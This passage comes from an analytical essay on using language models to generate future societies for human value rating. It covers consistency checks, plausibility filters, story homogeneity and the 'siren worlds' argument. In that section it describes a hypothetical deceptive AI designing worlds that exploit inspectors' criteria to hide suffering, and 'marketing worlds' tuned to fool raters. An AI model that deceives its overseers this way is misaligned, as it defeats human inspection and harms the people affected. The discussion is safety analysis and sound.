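Scenario analysts found a way to avoid much of this long before language models. They first check whether a short list of assumptions is consistent, and write the story only if it is.

In morphological analysis, analysts list the main factors and the possible states of each one. They then judge whether each pair of states can coexist, and discard any combination that contains an incompatible pair. Fifteen factors with three states each give about 14.3 million combinations, but only 945 pairs to judge. But checking pairs can miss conflicts among three or more states. For example, a clinic might be free for patients, receive no public money and receive no donations. Any two of these can be true together, but all three would leave nobody to pay the staff.

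Cross-impact balance also asks which states promote or hinder which others. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes the method, which he developed in 2001. Experts score each influence, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Here is an invented matrix for the clinic, with the influencing state on the left and the state it influences at the top:

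| | Use: common | Use: rare | Disputes: frequent | Disputes: few | Law: in force | Law: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use: common** | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Use: rare** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Disputes: frequent** | −1 | +1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| **Disputes: few** | +1 | −1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Law: in force** | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | | |
| **Law: none** | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | | |

The expert who filled this in thinks that common use leads to court disputes, that the disputes lead to a law on deleted memories, and that the law reassures people enough to use the clinic. The expert also thinks that the law prevents a few disputes and that disputes discourage a few people from going.

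A scenario $z$ picks one state for each factor. The score of state $l$ of factor $j$ is the sum of the influences on it from the states chosen for the other factors:

$$\theta_{j}(l) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, l)$$

The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state scores higher than the chosen one. Take the peaceful town, where use is common, disputes are few and a law is in force:

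| Factor | Chosen state | Its score | Score of the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | common | +1 + 2 = +3 | −3 |
| Disputes | few | −2 + 1 = −1 | +1 |
| Law | in force | +1 − 2 = −1 | +1 |

The peaceful town fails on two factors. With so many users, the influences favour frequent disputes, and without frequent disputes there isn't enough pressure for a law. If disputes are frequent, all three chosen states have the higher score (+1, +1 and +3), so that scenario is consistent. The only other consistent scenario among the eight has rare use, few disputes and no law. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions, and 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent.

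"Consistent" means something different here than in the story benchmarks. The peaceful town doesn't contradict itself and conflicts only with the expert's beliefs about cause and effect, so cross-impact balance largely tests plausibility. An expert with different beliefs can get a different result. Suppose the expert believes that a law prevents nearly all disputes (a score of −3 for frequent disputes instead of −1) and that common use is almost enough to produce a law by itself (+3 instead of +1), with the opposite entries changed to match. The peaceful town then passes, but so does a town with rare use, frequent disputes and no law, which might make the expert reconsider the new scores. Tracing a belief to its odd consequences would be much harder with an ordinary story.

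In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model to fill in the matrix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated five experts who debated Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated experts settled on 15 factors with three states each, which gave them 1,890 influences to score, and attached a confidence level to every score. The program then varied the scores at random, more widely where confidence was low, to test which scenarios stayed consistent. The debate transcripts exceed 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the reason for any score. But a single model simulated all five experts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

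Ross and Ross warn that consistency in this sense doesn't guarantee a coherent narrative. The method checks a set of states, but a story can reach those states through a sequence of events that makes no sense. Abdelwahed and colleagues' planner also checks the sequence. In their oil example, a united cartel imposes an embargo, which passes the check at that moment. If the cartel then splits, a divided cartel is left enforcing the embargo, which they regard as contradictory. They therefore add a rule that the cartel must be united at every point in the story when an embargo is in force. For the clinic, one such rule would be that a deleted memory stays deleted unless an event restores it. A language model could still break this rule when writing the story, but the checker could test for that specific violation.

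### Plausible, probable and familiar

For Abdelwahed and colleagues, a scenario is plausible if it can happen, however unlikely it is, and they treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. Probability works differently, because it falls with every detail that an author adds. If a story makes 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true is

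$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If the claims depend on one another, the story's probability could be anywhere from zero to 90%. Adding a claim can never make a story more probable, although it often makes the story more convincing. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the more detailed story more probable the conjunction fallacy.

Every detailed scenario has a low probability, so a low probability is no reason to reject one. It makes more sense to read the scenario as one example of a class of similar scenarios. In the clinic story, perhaps 4 of the 20 claims matter to the question: the clinic is safe, many people use it, disputes follow, and a law settles them. If each is 90% likely, all four are true 66% of the time. The other 16 are names, weather and dialogue, which the generator had to fill in. A rating of the story applies to the class only if it would stay roughly the same when these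 details change, and researchers can test this by having people rate several versions.

Familiarity is also different from plausibility. A story about a haunted house is familiar, but few people think it could happen. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, using ways of chilling a drink as examples. Chilling it with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence doesn't describe anything that could be true or false of a world. A plausibility screen should keep improbable events and reject impossible ones.

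### How far people and models agree about plausibility

In *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce*, Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini suggest uses for household products. Fifteen people marked the suggestions they found unlikely, with three judging each of the 2,925 suggestions. All three accepted 82.9% of them, which mostly reflects how ordinary the suggestions were. I calculated from the published counts that two randomly chosen raters of the same suggestion agreed 88.8% of the time. If everyone had rejected suggestions at random, at the average rate of 6.8%, they would have agreed 87.4% of the time.

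Raters hardly agreed on which suggestions were implausible. Of the 499 suggestions that at least one rater rejected, all three rejected only seven. The strictest rater rejected 21.5% of suggestions and the most lenient 2.4%. Hagiri and colleagues classed only eight of the 89 suggestions that at least two raters rejected as unrealistic. Most of the others misused the product or weren't really about using it. People will probably disagree at least as much about a town in 2080 as these raters did about kitchen mats. Barnett and colleagues' high plausibility scores also came from a near and recognisable setting.

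Language models' internal representations track plausibility somewhat better than their outputs do. The obvious measure of plausibility, the probability a model assigns to a sentence, also depends on word choice and other things unrelated to what can happen. Lepori and colleagues instead took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as a probable and an impossible one, and subtracted the model's internal representation of the second from that of the first. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave a direction $\bar v$ in the model's internal space. To classify a new pair with representations $r_1$ and $r_2$, they compared $r_1 \cdot \bar v$ with $r_2 \cdot \bar v$. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked as well as sentence probability or better, sometimes much better. Sentences that fell between the categories in this space were also the ones that people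 disagreed about.

During training, the models first learned to recognize inconceivable sentences, then to tell probable events from impossible ones, and then probable from improbable. The last distinction they learned, between improbable and impossible, is also hard for young children, and it matters most for screening.

These were short sentences about everyday events, and the models were small. Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues (2024), in *PROBELM*, come a little closer to testing judgments about the future. They gave ten small models facts recorded after their training data ended, each mixed with ten less plausible alternatives, and had the models rank them. One example concerns a Brazilian footballer at a Spanish club who was about to become a Spanish citizen. Models that knew more facts weren't necessarily better at this. Models also tended to do worse when the test facts came longer after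 their training data, and the longest gap was little more than a year. The test treats whatever happened next as the most plausible outcome, so it partly measures probability. None of this evidence shows how well current models or people can tell an unlikely society from an impossible one.

### What filtering by plausibility costs

Researchers want to remove nonsensical futures, which waste raters' time and produce ratings nobody can interpret. But the futures they most want people to judge are unfamiliar, and so tend to look implausible. ReQueST involves a related choice about how heavily to penalize improbable trajectories.

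Suppose a generator produces 100 futures, of which 60 are familiar, 20 are unfamiliar but possible, and 20 are nonsense (the numbers are invented). A strict filter passes 95% of the familiar futures, 30% of the unfamiliar ones and 10% of the nonsense. That leaves 57 familiar futures, 6 unfamiliar ones and 2 that are nonsense. The filter has removed 90% of the nonsense, but also 70% of the unfamiliar futures, which are the ones the study was for. A lenient filter might pass 70% of the unfamiliar futures and 40% of the nonsense. Raters would then have to tell 14 unfamiliar futures apart from 8 that are nonsense.

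Shell's scenario planning shows how an overall impression of plausibility can mislead. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the oil company's "surprise-free" scenario of the early 1970s described a united cartel in a peaceful region. A filter based on what seemed natural at the time would have favoured that scenario over the one with a war and an embargo, which is roughly what happened in 1973. A plausibility filter also works against scenario planners' aim of challenging what the organisation expects.

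The main reply is to judge each causal step instead of the story as a whole. For example, a procedure that weakens one chosen memory passes clinical trials, and a hospital offers it to trauma patients. Other people ask for it, and a private clinic accepts them. Someone then deletes the memory of signing a contract, and the other party sues. The town at the end of the story can be arbitrarily strange, as long as each step could happen given everything before it. The planner of Abdelwahed and colleagues already checks events in this way.

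This is a good reply, though it needs support from the other methods.

Checking step by step makes disagreements specific. A critic who finds the private clinic implausible can point to that step, and the author can fix it or supply a different route. Each step is also a short description of a single event, the kind of text Lepori and colleagues tested, so there is more reason to trust a model's judgement of a step than of a whole society.

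The check doesn't cover things that fail to happen. In the town without legal disputes, every event could be believable, but it is implausible that nobody sues. Cross-impact balance catches this because it requires a reason for every state, including "few disputes", so the two checks work better together than either does alone.

Another weakness is that an author who wants a particular ending can divide the route to it into steps so small that each looks plausible. If thirty independent steps each have a 95% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is only 21%. The ending may still be plausible, but a chain of likely steps is no evidence that the ending is likely.

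The reply is weakest for futures that differ most from the present. Someone judging whether a court in 2080 would accept a sealed record of a deleted memory has to rely on beliefs about present-day courts, and those beliefs may no longer apply. Cross-impact balance has a similar limit. Ross and Ross note that it searches for stable combinations and doesn't model breaks in which the system itself changes.

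How much plausibility matters depends on what the ratings are for. A government that wants to prepare for memory clinics needs futures with believable steps. For someone who wants to know whether people value knowing their own past, it seems best to discard only futures that are self-contradictory or contain an impossible step, keep unlikely ones, and ask about plausibility separately.

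## The generator's preference for familiar stories

A language model given little guidance keeps writing the same few stories. A plausibility filter can't add the missing kinds of futures, because it can only discard what the model has written. Raters can't judge futures they never see, so the repetition makes their ratings less informative.

### How alike the stories are

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models from different developers, using prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contain at least one of the same 11 words. Half contain a lighthouse, and a quarter have a character called Elias. The 11 words also include Mara, Elara, clockmaker and librarian.

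A request this bare is an extreme case, since any brief about a town in 2080 would include more detail. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but their figures are for bare prompts. Shared words also don't prove that the plots are the same.

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) studied plots in *Echoes in AI*. They gave GPT-4 the opening of a Kafka short story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's story, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembles this. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18. A bakery is mentioned as a landmark in 16.

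They then built a score for how unusual each event in a story is. They cut the story into segments of 30 or 50 words. For segment $i$, they go back to each earlier point $j$, have a model write 20 new continuations from there, and use GPT-4 to check how many contain a similar event. With $p_{i,j}$ for that share, the score is

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

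The weights $\lambda^j$ are largest for the earliest points, so an event's score drops most when the model generates it after seeing only a little of the story. An event that appears in half the continuations from every point scores 0.69, and an event that appears in 1 of every 20 scores 3.0. An event that never appears scores 13.8, apparently because the program replaces a share of zero with one in a million before taking the logarithm. Because of this jump, a story's average mostly reflects how many of its events never appear in the continuations.

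Xu and colleagues compared stories by people, GPT-4 and Llama 3, using 50 prompts from an online writing forum and 50 openings of television plot summaries. The human stories scored significantly higher, and in a subset of 40 they scored more than six points above Llama 3's. But a high score for a human story means only that a model rarely reproduces what the person wrote, and another person might have written the same thing.

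Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories that different people wrote for the same prompt. They took 44 prompts from the same forum, each with two human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote two stories for each prompt. A judge then read a reference story and two others, and decided which of the two had a plot more similar to the reference.

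For most of the models, the judge picked the same model's other story as closer to the reference in 80 to 90% of cases. When the reference was written by a person, the judge picked the other human story in only 30.8% of cases and a machine's story in the rest. This large comparison used an automatic judge that agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, but the annotators' own choices showed the same pattern in a smaller sample of 100 comparisons.

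It may seem odd that a machine's story is closer to a person's than another person's is. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models converge on an average story, and simple geometry shows why that would have this effect. If human stories are points scattered around a centre $m$ with variance $\sigma^2$, then for two of them, $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|X-Y|^2 = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|X-m|^2 = \sigma^2$$

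A story at the centre of the distribution is closer to a typical story than two typical stories are to each other, so someone who reads a single machine-written future may find it entirely representative. The generator's preference for familiar stories shows only in a large set, which no individual rater sees.

Some claims about sameness are overstated. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known argument that language models all produce the same open-ended answers. The argument relied on comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same question will look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity after allowing for this. The comparison by Thennal D K and Hatzel avoids the problem because the people and models in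 it answered the same prompts.

### Where the repetition comes from

The simplest explanation would be that the training text is full of lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno checked this for OLMo 3, a model with public training data. These are some of the frequencies they found, per million words:

| Word | Stories by the four models | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining text | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data |
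|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

The dominance of these words clearly doesn't come from pretraining text. Post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to respond to requests, is a more likely source. OLMo 3's post-training had three stages. The share of stories containing one of the 11 words is 3.0% in the data for the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers; 8.0% in the second, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers; and 10.9% in the third, reinforcement learning. Even in the later stages, about nine in ten stories contain none of the words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the data can't explain why the words became dominant, which means that something in training must amplify them.

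Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a candidate. They argue that people who rate answers favour familiar text, whatever its merits. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the answer that a pretrained model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. If the reward contains a bonus of $\alpha$ times the log-probability of an answer, and training holds the model to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with strength $\beta$, then among equally good answers the trained model ends up with

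$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a model ends 60% of its memory-clinic stories with a reconciliation, 30% with regret and 10% with a town that is simply different from then on, and that all three endings are equally good. With $\gamma = 2$, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With $\gamma = 5$, the third ending turns up about once in 8,000 stories. (The shares and the values of $\gamma$ are invented.)

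This explanation is convincing for stock endings but less so for the name Elias, which is rare in ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning may have made the name common first, and preference training may then have made it more common still, but that is a guess.

Variety can also disappear before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of OLMo 3 through the same training stages with different data. Variety fell most steeply during supervised fine-tuning in the version trained on answers from only two other models, but during the preference stage when the examples came from more sources. On some tasks, almost all the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can also be more varied than the human text it should match, depending on the model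 and the dataset.

Refusal training is a third possible cause. Developers train models to avoid sexual, violent and extremist content, and many good stories need some of it. Hamilton and Mimno found that the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data include a lot of fan fiction and adult material, and they speculate that training steers the model towards the few harmless stories that remain, such as those about lighthouses. Barnett and colleagues suspected something similar about the discrimination stories that GPT-4 never wrote. This explanation fits the evidence, but neither study tests it. A direct test would compare two copies of a model that differ only in their refusal training.

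### Which futures a generator favours

Repeated plots matter more than repeated details such as lighthouses. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) found that the plots vary little. They had gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts like "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her hometown, where a developer wants to demolish the old buildings or people have lost touch with their history. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. Norwegian stories add forest spirits, and in one from Ghana the protagonist teaches the young people traditional dances, but the plot hardly changes. The stories turn real conflicts into mild ones and contain almost no romance.

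The study covers one small, old model, and none of the prompts asked for a story set in the future. Its account of the plots is based on a close reading of some of the 11,800 stories, not a count of all their endings. The pattern is still worrying for anyone who wants to generate futures, because in these stories change is a threat and the solution is to restore what was there before. If a generator wrote about the memory clinic this way, a resident would regret her deletion, find a box of photographs and bring the town together for a day of remembrance. Raters would then never see a society in which the change lasted.

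Nobody seems to have counted the endings or the politics of a large set of model-written futures. Related work suggests that the outlook depends on the task, and models seem to favor reconciliation in stories and warnings in lists of consequences. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that in simulated group conversations, models express more agreement, praise and optimism than people do, and stick more closely to whatever the first speaker raised. A multi-agent simulation of the town might therefore settle its disputes too easily. But when Fröhling and colleagues asked for the consequences of an AI product without assigning attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks.

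#### Do forecasts lean optimistic?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a lean in numerical forecasts. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, business, health and policy. For each one, they asked a model for the probability of success, $s^+$, and separately for the probability of failure, $s^-$, both out of 100. Their score is

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-)$$

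A positive score counts as optimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models averaged between 4.2 and 16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −7.7. When a scenario stated the odds, all the models repeated them correctly, and their answers no longer leaned either way.

Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 pretrained models with the chat versions made from them to see what post-training does. The score fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four from Meta's Llama family. Post-training thus has a large effect, and whether it raises or lowers the score depends on how the developer does it.

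However, the score doesn't measure optimism. It equals $s^+ + s^- - 100$, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that gives success 70 and failure 45 scores +15, and so does a pessimistic model that gives success 45 and failure 70. A model that always gives success 100 and failure 0 scores zero. The benchmark shows that most models overrate whichever outcome the question names, while two of them underrate it. Cho and Koshiyama also define separate figures for the two answers, which could reveal whether a model favors success or failure.

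In another test, they added one sentence of good or bad news to a scenario, for example that a company's founder has ten years of experience in the industry or has never run a start-up. Switching between good and bad news moved the estimates by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A researcher who mentions in the brief that a respected hospital runs the memory clinic may therefore unintentionally decide how the future turns out.

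### What the value model never sees

Suppose that one kind of future, such as a town that deletes memories and is lastingly content with the result, makes up one in 1,000 of a generator's stories. The probability that 1,000 independent samples contain none is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Reducing this to 5% takes about 3,000 samples. If the story never appears, the value model has to extrapolate, and models that agree on familiar cases can extrapolate quite differently, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with theirs.

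Researchers normally test a value model on ratings that they held back from training. This test won't reveal the problem if the held-back futures come from the same generator, because they lack the same kinds of story as the training futures. The value model can predict their ratings very well and still be wrong about the contented town.

A generator can also cover the right topic and give it the same moral every time. Suppose it writes 200 stories about towns with a memory clinic, and in all of them the residents come to regret what they deleted. Raters give these towns an average of 4, and otherwise similar towns without a clinic an average of 7. Let $d$ be 1 if people delete memories and 0 if not, let $r$ be 1 if they regret it, and suppose the value model has the form

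$$V = 7 + a\,d + b\,r$$

Since $d$ and $r$ are equal in every story, the ratings show only that $a + b = -3$. People may object to deletion itself ($a = -3$, $b = 0$) or only to the regret ($a = 0$, $b = -3$). A town that deletes memories without regret is worth 4 in the first case and 7 in the second.

A repeated moral is harder to notice than a missing topic. If 200 stories about memory clinics all had the same moral, a list of topics would still show that memory clinics were covered. To find the repetition, researchers would have to count how often each outcome occurs within each topic.

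### Remedies

The easiest remedies have had limited success. Thennal D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories, showed each one all the earlier stories, and asked for something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but model-written stories stayed much closer to one another than to human ones. Raising the temperature setting, which makes word choice more random, clearly helped only a version of OLMo without preference training.

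Their test records which of two stories is closer but not by how much, so it could miss a moderate improvement. That may be why Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increases the diversity of short answers, which they measured more directly.

In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models choose from 200 constraints for a story, such as features of its plot, characters, setting or style. When the instructions called for something unconventional, the models chose constraints on events 19% less often and on characters 29% less often, but constraints on setting 36% more often. If their writing follows the same pattern, asking for a more creative future will make the setting stranger but leave the events familiar.

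#### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five stories at once, with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one story at a time, and it recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before post-training. The probabilities may not be essential. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions after 100 attempts when the prompt just requested all the answers, and 87.2% when it also requested probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8% of the answers compared with 92.4% without them.

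Models also seem to be better at describing a range of outcomes than at choosing from it at random (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026). A researcher could therefore have the model list possible outcomes for the clinic, use an ordinary program to pick one at random, and then have the model write that story. If the goal is to learn people's values, the program should pick all outcomes equally often, regardless of how likely they are. *Intent Factored Generation* takes a related approach, in which the model first generates keywords or a summary with a lot of randomness and then writes the full text.

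However, a list eventually stops adding new outcomes as it gets longer. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods designed to diversify a small set of answers start to produce repeats in a longer search. A list is also limited to outcomes the model generates.

Xu and colleagues tried a search similar to ReQueST's search for novel trajectories. GPT-4 wrote a story piece by piece, generating 100 candidates for each piece, and a program kept the candidate that scored highest for unusual events. The finished story scored 5.3 points higher than one written in a single pass, but took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model. In a stricter test that used 100 continuations instead of 20, it scored 3.8, while a human story on the same prompt scored 10.2. These figures come from a single story, so they are only a rough indication.

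#### Other models, and models without post-training

Using several models adds less variety than one might hope. When Xu and colleagues checked Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the forum prompts. Llama 3 and GPT-4 largely repeat the same events. In the study by Thennal D K and Hatzel, human annotators judged a model's story closer to another model's than to a person's 91% of the time. Several models are still better than one, because they may refuse different things, and one might easily depict a harm that another can't.

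Base models, which have had no post-training, keep more of the variety in human text but are hard to direct. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base version of OLMo 7B because its stories were incoherent and ran over the word limit. Larger base models should do better, and even an unreliable one could supply one-line ideas for another model to write up.

#### Categories and seeds from people

The most dependable remedy is to name what the stories should contain. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each. On questions with many correct answers, this covered up to five times as many of them. Barnett and colleagues did the same by hand with their 50 harms. Naming a kind of future in the prompt can be enough to get it on the first attempt, even if it would otherwise appear once in 1,000 samples. Naming fails if the generator can't write that kind of story at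 all, which happened with 11 of the 50 harms.

To keep the stories from repeating the same moral, the categories have to include outcomes. For example, combining ten topics, four outcomes (people regret the change, get used to it, come to depend on it, or divide over it) and three groups who might benefit gives 120 briefs. A checker can then confirm that each story has the outcome in its brief, since a generator that tends towards reconciliation may return to it in the last paragraph.

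People could also supply seeds, which are short premises for the model to develop. A good premise helps. Xu and colleagues found that prompts that led people to write unusual stories tended to do the same for GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.48. But every prompt in the study by Thennal D K and Hatzel was a premise written by a person, and the models still developed each one in much the same way. Varied seeds can still lead to familiar plots, so it seems better to ask people how the future ends, or what happens halfway through, than only how it begins.

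### Do people write more varied futures?

People repeat stories too. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the American company Hallmark was making nearly identical romantic television films long before language models existed. In 1928, the folklorist Vladimir Propp described about 100 Russian folktales as sequences of only 31 kinds of event. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, similarly used 34 kinds of event to describe 100 popular Chinese web novels, a genre that depends on standard plots. Visions of the future also repeat familiar scenarios, such as the robot uprising, the surveillance state and the ruined city. If the futures people write are just as repetitive as the generator's, replacing it with human writers would cost more for little benefit.

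The comparison by Thennal D K and Hatzel comes closest to settling this, and it favours people. But they used only forum stories with at least 100 upvotes, which readers may have upvoted for being unusual, and not all the prompts were about the future. The examples of lighthouses and festivals can't settle the question, nor can Xu and colleagues' score, which compares people only with machines.

Comparing many authors with one model is the right comparison here because a researcher who needs 100 futures can either sample a model 100 times or pay 100 people to write one each. A single person who wrote 100 stories would repeat themselves too, but that would matter only if the aim were to compare the creativity of a person and a model.

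A first test on futures could use stories that already exist. Kieslich and colleagues collected 119 from people about AI and the news, and Barnett and colleagues' pilot produced 100 from GPT-4. The existing list of harms came only from the human stories, so a fair test would build a new list from both sets. It would then count how many types of harm and how many different endings appear in 100 stories from each. GPT-4 would have an advantage because it was told to cover all ten themes, so if people still covered more, the result would be hard to dismiss. Repeating the test with a current model and a brief set in 2080 would require new stories from both people and the model.

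## Futures that are selected or written to win approval

Generators keep returning to lighthouses and reconciliations without being asked. Raters face a different problem when a person or program chooses a future because it scores well. Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 versions of the town with the memory clinic and recommends the one that raters like best. Its high score could mean that the town is a good place to live, or that its faults are in parts the raters didn't examine.

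In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that the danger grows with the size of the search. He begins by imagining a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its developers allow it only to design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect the worlds, and if they approve of one, the plan makes it real. The AI can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show, but it can still design a siren world, which looks irresistible and conceals terrible suffering.

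Even a careful inspector can be fooled by such a future. In Armstrong's example, the world looks strange and a little frightening at first, but something about it makes the inspector want to look closer. The longer the inspector explores, the more the world seems to confirm ideas about a good life that they had never managed to put into words. They find a satisfying answer to every doubt. The world does contain suffering, but at a level of complexity that no human mind can examine.

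This is possible because any inspection is far simpler than a world. Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything inspectors bring with them, including their values, how they follow up a first impression, the statistics they ask for and their tricks for finding out what is really happening. Raters of the town might check the residents' happiness, the clinic's safety record and the court files. Someone who knew this list could put the misery in a neighbouring town, where the people everyone has chosen to forget now live.

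### Siren worlds without a designer

The evil AI is in the argument only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds will find them, whatever the people running the search intend.

Suppose that one world in 1,000 is acceptable, that one in a million is a siren world, and that raters always score siren worlds above everything else. (The proportions are invented.) The chance that $N$ random worlds include at least one siren is

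$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

| Worlds searched | Expected number of acceptable worlds | Expected number of sirens | Chance of at least one siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

A search through 10,000 worlds will probably end well, since it should find about ten acceptable worlds and has only a 1% chance of including a siren. A search through a billion worlds finds a million acceptable ones, but it also finds about a thousand sirens that rank above all the acceptable worlds.

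The size of the search matters because the search selects the top-ranked world, which is a siren whenever the search includes one. Armstrong gave this explanation in the comments under the post, replying to a reader who correctly noted that the first world drawn has the same probability of being a siren in a small search as in a large one, but wrongly concluded that size can't matter.

A search can also be too small. With these proportions, 100 worlds would most likely include no acceptable one. The best size is about 6,900 worlds, which gives a 99.2% chance of ending up with an acceptable one. In practice, nobody knows the proportions, so nobody can calculate the best size.

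### Marketing worlds

Armstrong considers the possibility that worlds as good as they look greatly outnumber siren worlds, since it is presumably easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and disguise it perfectly. He counters with the marketing world, which contains no deliberately hidden evil. Everything in it serves to impress the inspector, and it may be terrible in other respects.

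He imagines two superintelligences whose worlds an outsider will score on the same scale. One looks after happy, independent people. The other has puppets that display whatever the scale rewards, and an observer can't tell them from people. The puppets will probably score higher, because happy people don't spend their time proving their happiness to a possible observer.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If one program filters worlds by a summary, a second program examines those that remain, and a person reviews them last, the search favours worlds that do well at all three stages.

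#### Is the highest-rated world bad, or only disappointing?

One of the best objections in the comments is that Armstrong has shown less than he claims. The world that people rate highest is probably not the best one for them, but it doesn't follow that it is worse than a randomly chosen acceptable world. If ratings were unrelated to value among acceptable worlds, the top-rated one would be average. People design their ratings to track value, so it should be better than average.

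A standard statistical model supports this. Let a world's rating be its true value plus an error, $R = V + E$, where $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid R] = \tfrac{1}{2}R$$

The top-rated of 1,000 worlds will have a rating of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, measured in standard deviations of $V$. For a million worlds, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. Both ratings are about twice the true value, but the larger search still finds a better world.

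Armstrong replies that looking good and being good compete for resources. The world with the most bananas, for example, probably has no apples. Suppose the council of the town with the clinic has 10 million to spend. It spends $v$ million on things that visitors notice, such as gardens and a beautiful waiting room, and the rest on care for people who regret a deletion. Raters see only the gardens and the waiting room, so their ratings rise with $v$. Suppose the town's true value is $v(10-v)$, because each kind of spending is worth little without the other. As $v$ goes from 1 to 5, the value rises from 9 to 25 along with the ratings. After that the value falls while the ratings keep rising, and at $v = 10$ the town has the highest possible rating and a value of zero.

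Another commenter similarly wrote that ordinary worlds that seem better tend to be better, but that the correlation may turn negative among worlds that already seem very good.

Which model is right therefore depends on the kind of errors raters make. If the errors are moderate and random, the top-rated future is only disappointing. It can be terrible if some errors are rare but enormous, as with siren worlds, or if looking good comes at the expense of something that matters. There is no obvious way to tell in advance which kind of error people will make when they rate a future society, which is a good reason to avoid very large searches.

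#### Do good things come together?

A reader argued that values are too interconnected to separate in this way. A society with a low abortion rate would probably also have less poverty, less sexism and fewer unwanted pregnancies, because these share causes. Likewise, engineers who design a car to be fast and efficient will make it aerodynamic, even if nobody asks them to.

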